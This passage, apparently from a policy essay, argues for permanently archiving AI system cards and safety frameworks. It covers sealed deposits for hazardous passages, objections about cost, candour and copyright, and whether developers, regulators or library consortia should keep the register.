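| Missing disclosures | Customers' software can reject incomplete cards | Automated scoring finds missing sections | – | – |

None of the four includes deposit with outside archives, tombstones or a retention period among its main recommendations, probably because they were written with current users in mind, and those users need the newest information.

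Brundage and colleagues state this preference most plainly when they call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They are right that an old finding shouldn't reassure a customer about a model that has since changed. But an expired finding is still good evidence of what an auditor concluded at the time, so their public tracker should keep it and mark it as expired.

At the second of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors verify that the system they examine is the one the company has deployed, which no archive can do. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit might cost $1 million or more. An archived report of that check would be far stronger evidence than a snapshot name in a system card, which is only the developer's own statement.

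Rejecting incomplete cards is also promising. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that a customer's software could block a system from going into use if, for instance, its card had no security contact. A bank or government department could also require the card to come with a receipt from an archive. That would give developers a commercial reason to deposit their cards, much as browsers gave certificate companies a reason to use public logs.

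### Objections to permanent records

#### Companies may disclose less

Company lawyers may well advise publishing less if they know that every sentence will remain available. Anthropic was heavily criticised for a silent safeguard that it had chosen to disclose, and another company might not have disclosed it.

Chae and colleagues discuss a related worry, that mandatory disclosures impose costs and crowd out more useful information. They answer that model cards are for technically capable readers, unlike the privacy notices that consumers ignore. This doesn't really address the lawyer's concern, because capable readers are the ones who might use an old card against the company.

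There is little evidence on whether keeping permanent records makes companies disclose less. Anthropic has kept every version of its scaling policy online and still publishes very long system cards, but a company that keeps old versions voluntarily may worry about them less than most. Companies that file with the SEC accept permanent records of their corrections, though they have little choice under the law.

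Companies are likely to be somewhat less candid where disclosure is voluntary. The law can set a minimum content, as California's does, which should limit this by preventing cautious companies from publishing nothing. The loss should also be limited because companies already can't count on old text disappearing when they edit a card, since bloggers and web archives may have copies.

#### Some details may be dangerous

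A developer might discover that its card explains too clearly how to get around a biological-weapons filter. Brundage and colleagues note that even test questions and answer keys in this area may contain information that shouldn't circulate. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a system's design and general hazards, but share exact attack methods only through trusted channels.

Permanent preservation can allow for this through a sealed deposit:

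1. The developer asks the archives to close the file and can have this done immediately.
2. The archives keep the original where only a regulator, a court or an approved auditor can read it.
3. A tombstone appears at the public address with the date, the kind of hazard and the name of whoever approved the closure.
4. The developer publishes a new version without the dangerous passage, and an independent reviewer confirms within, say, 30 days that it removed nothing else.

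The last step prevents a company from calling an embarrassing passage hazardous. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar protections for audit reports. An auditor would attest that the public summary is fair, and arbitration would settle disputes about redactions.

If a developer removes a single percentage from a plain-text file but leaves the original's hash public, an outsider could recover the figure by trying every plausible percentage until the file's hash matches. Adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the archive keeps the number with the sealed original. The developer would have to do this on release day for any file it might later need to close.

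Sealing dangerous text makes it harder to find, and deleting it would do no more, because neither can remove copies that people have already downloaded.

#### Readers may mistake an old version for the current one

A clear notice on the page for each old version would largely prevent this. The notice should be on the page, not in the PDF, because adding it to the file would change the hash. A reader who has downloaded the old PDF won't see the notice, so the file should contain its own identifier that the reader can look up, included from the start.

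#### Small developers would have to pay

Storage costs little. The Fable 5 card is about 26 megabytes, so a company that published 100 files of that size every year would produce 26 gigabytes in a decade, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

Staff time costs more, especially for listing changes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect automation to do most of the work, since the software that builds a system already has its version numbers and settings. The same software could also produce the hash and the redline, but a person would still need to judge which changes were material.

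Small developers could reasonably have fewer duties. They might need only an identifier, a hash and one deposit for each card, all of which a site that hosts open models could provide automatically. The remaining requirements could apply to the large developers that California's law already covers. Preservation is cheap by the standards of AI oversight. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most basic audit would cost around $300,000 to $600,000.

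#### Archives may lack permission to copy

System cards are usually copyrighted, and an archive that republishes one may need the developer's permission or a legal exception. Zhu released the study's own data under an open licence but left the frameworks under their owners' terms, redistributing them only so researchers could verify the findings. A developer might try to have a document removed from such a collection.

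The simplest remedy is a sentence in every disclosure that allows anyone to keep and share unaltered copies. This would not give away any rights to the model. If a developer refused, a law could require it to grant this permission for the documents it must publish by law. Until then, an archive could keep its copy closed and publish only the hash, date and description. Readers could at least find out that the document existed and ask for access.

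### Who should hold the register

Developers are the obvious starting point because they know what they have published and when. But they can change their minds, as Anthropic apparently did with its compliance framework, and they are unlikely to list their own cards as missing.

A regulator can demand documents and punish delay. The EU's AI Office is already well placed to do this because, as Zhu notes, companies following the code must send it every framework update within five business days, with a changelog. The office could publish the date and hash of each update without revealing any confidential text. However, a regulator might remove records for political reasons or fail to enforce its rules. The FTC removed old posts after its leadership changed, and the FDA has rarely used its powers against sponsors that report trial results late. A national regulator would also struggle to cover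 foreign companies.

Libraries are better at keeping things for decades and have little reason to favour a developer. But a library can't compel anyone to submit a card, and may not have the staff to notice when one is overdue. Automation would help it spot overdue cards. Mamirov and colleagues searched for and scored the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, though a person would have to check the results before calling a company late.

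A consortium of libraries, universities and developers could share the work and survive the loss of any one member. Its main risk is financial dependence on the companies it monitors. Discussing the same problem for auditors, Brundage and colleagues mention that other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides around 10% or 15% of its fees. If the twelve developers with safety frameworks shared a register's budget equally, each would provide about 8%. If the three richest paid for most of it, each could easily exceed those thresholds.

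Splitting the job seems safest, although nobody has tried it for AI. Developers would submit each version on release day. A regulator would decide what was due and pursue anything late, while a group of libraries would keep the files and publish their hashes. Neither a company nor a new government could then remove a document alone. One organisation would need clear responsibility for the index, or each might assume that another was maintaining it.

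Outsiders can begin this work without a law. For safety frameworks, Zhu's collection already does much of what an index should, and it has a permanent identifier and a public list of corrections. But it depends on one researcher, so the most urgent step is probably to find an institution willing to take it over.
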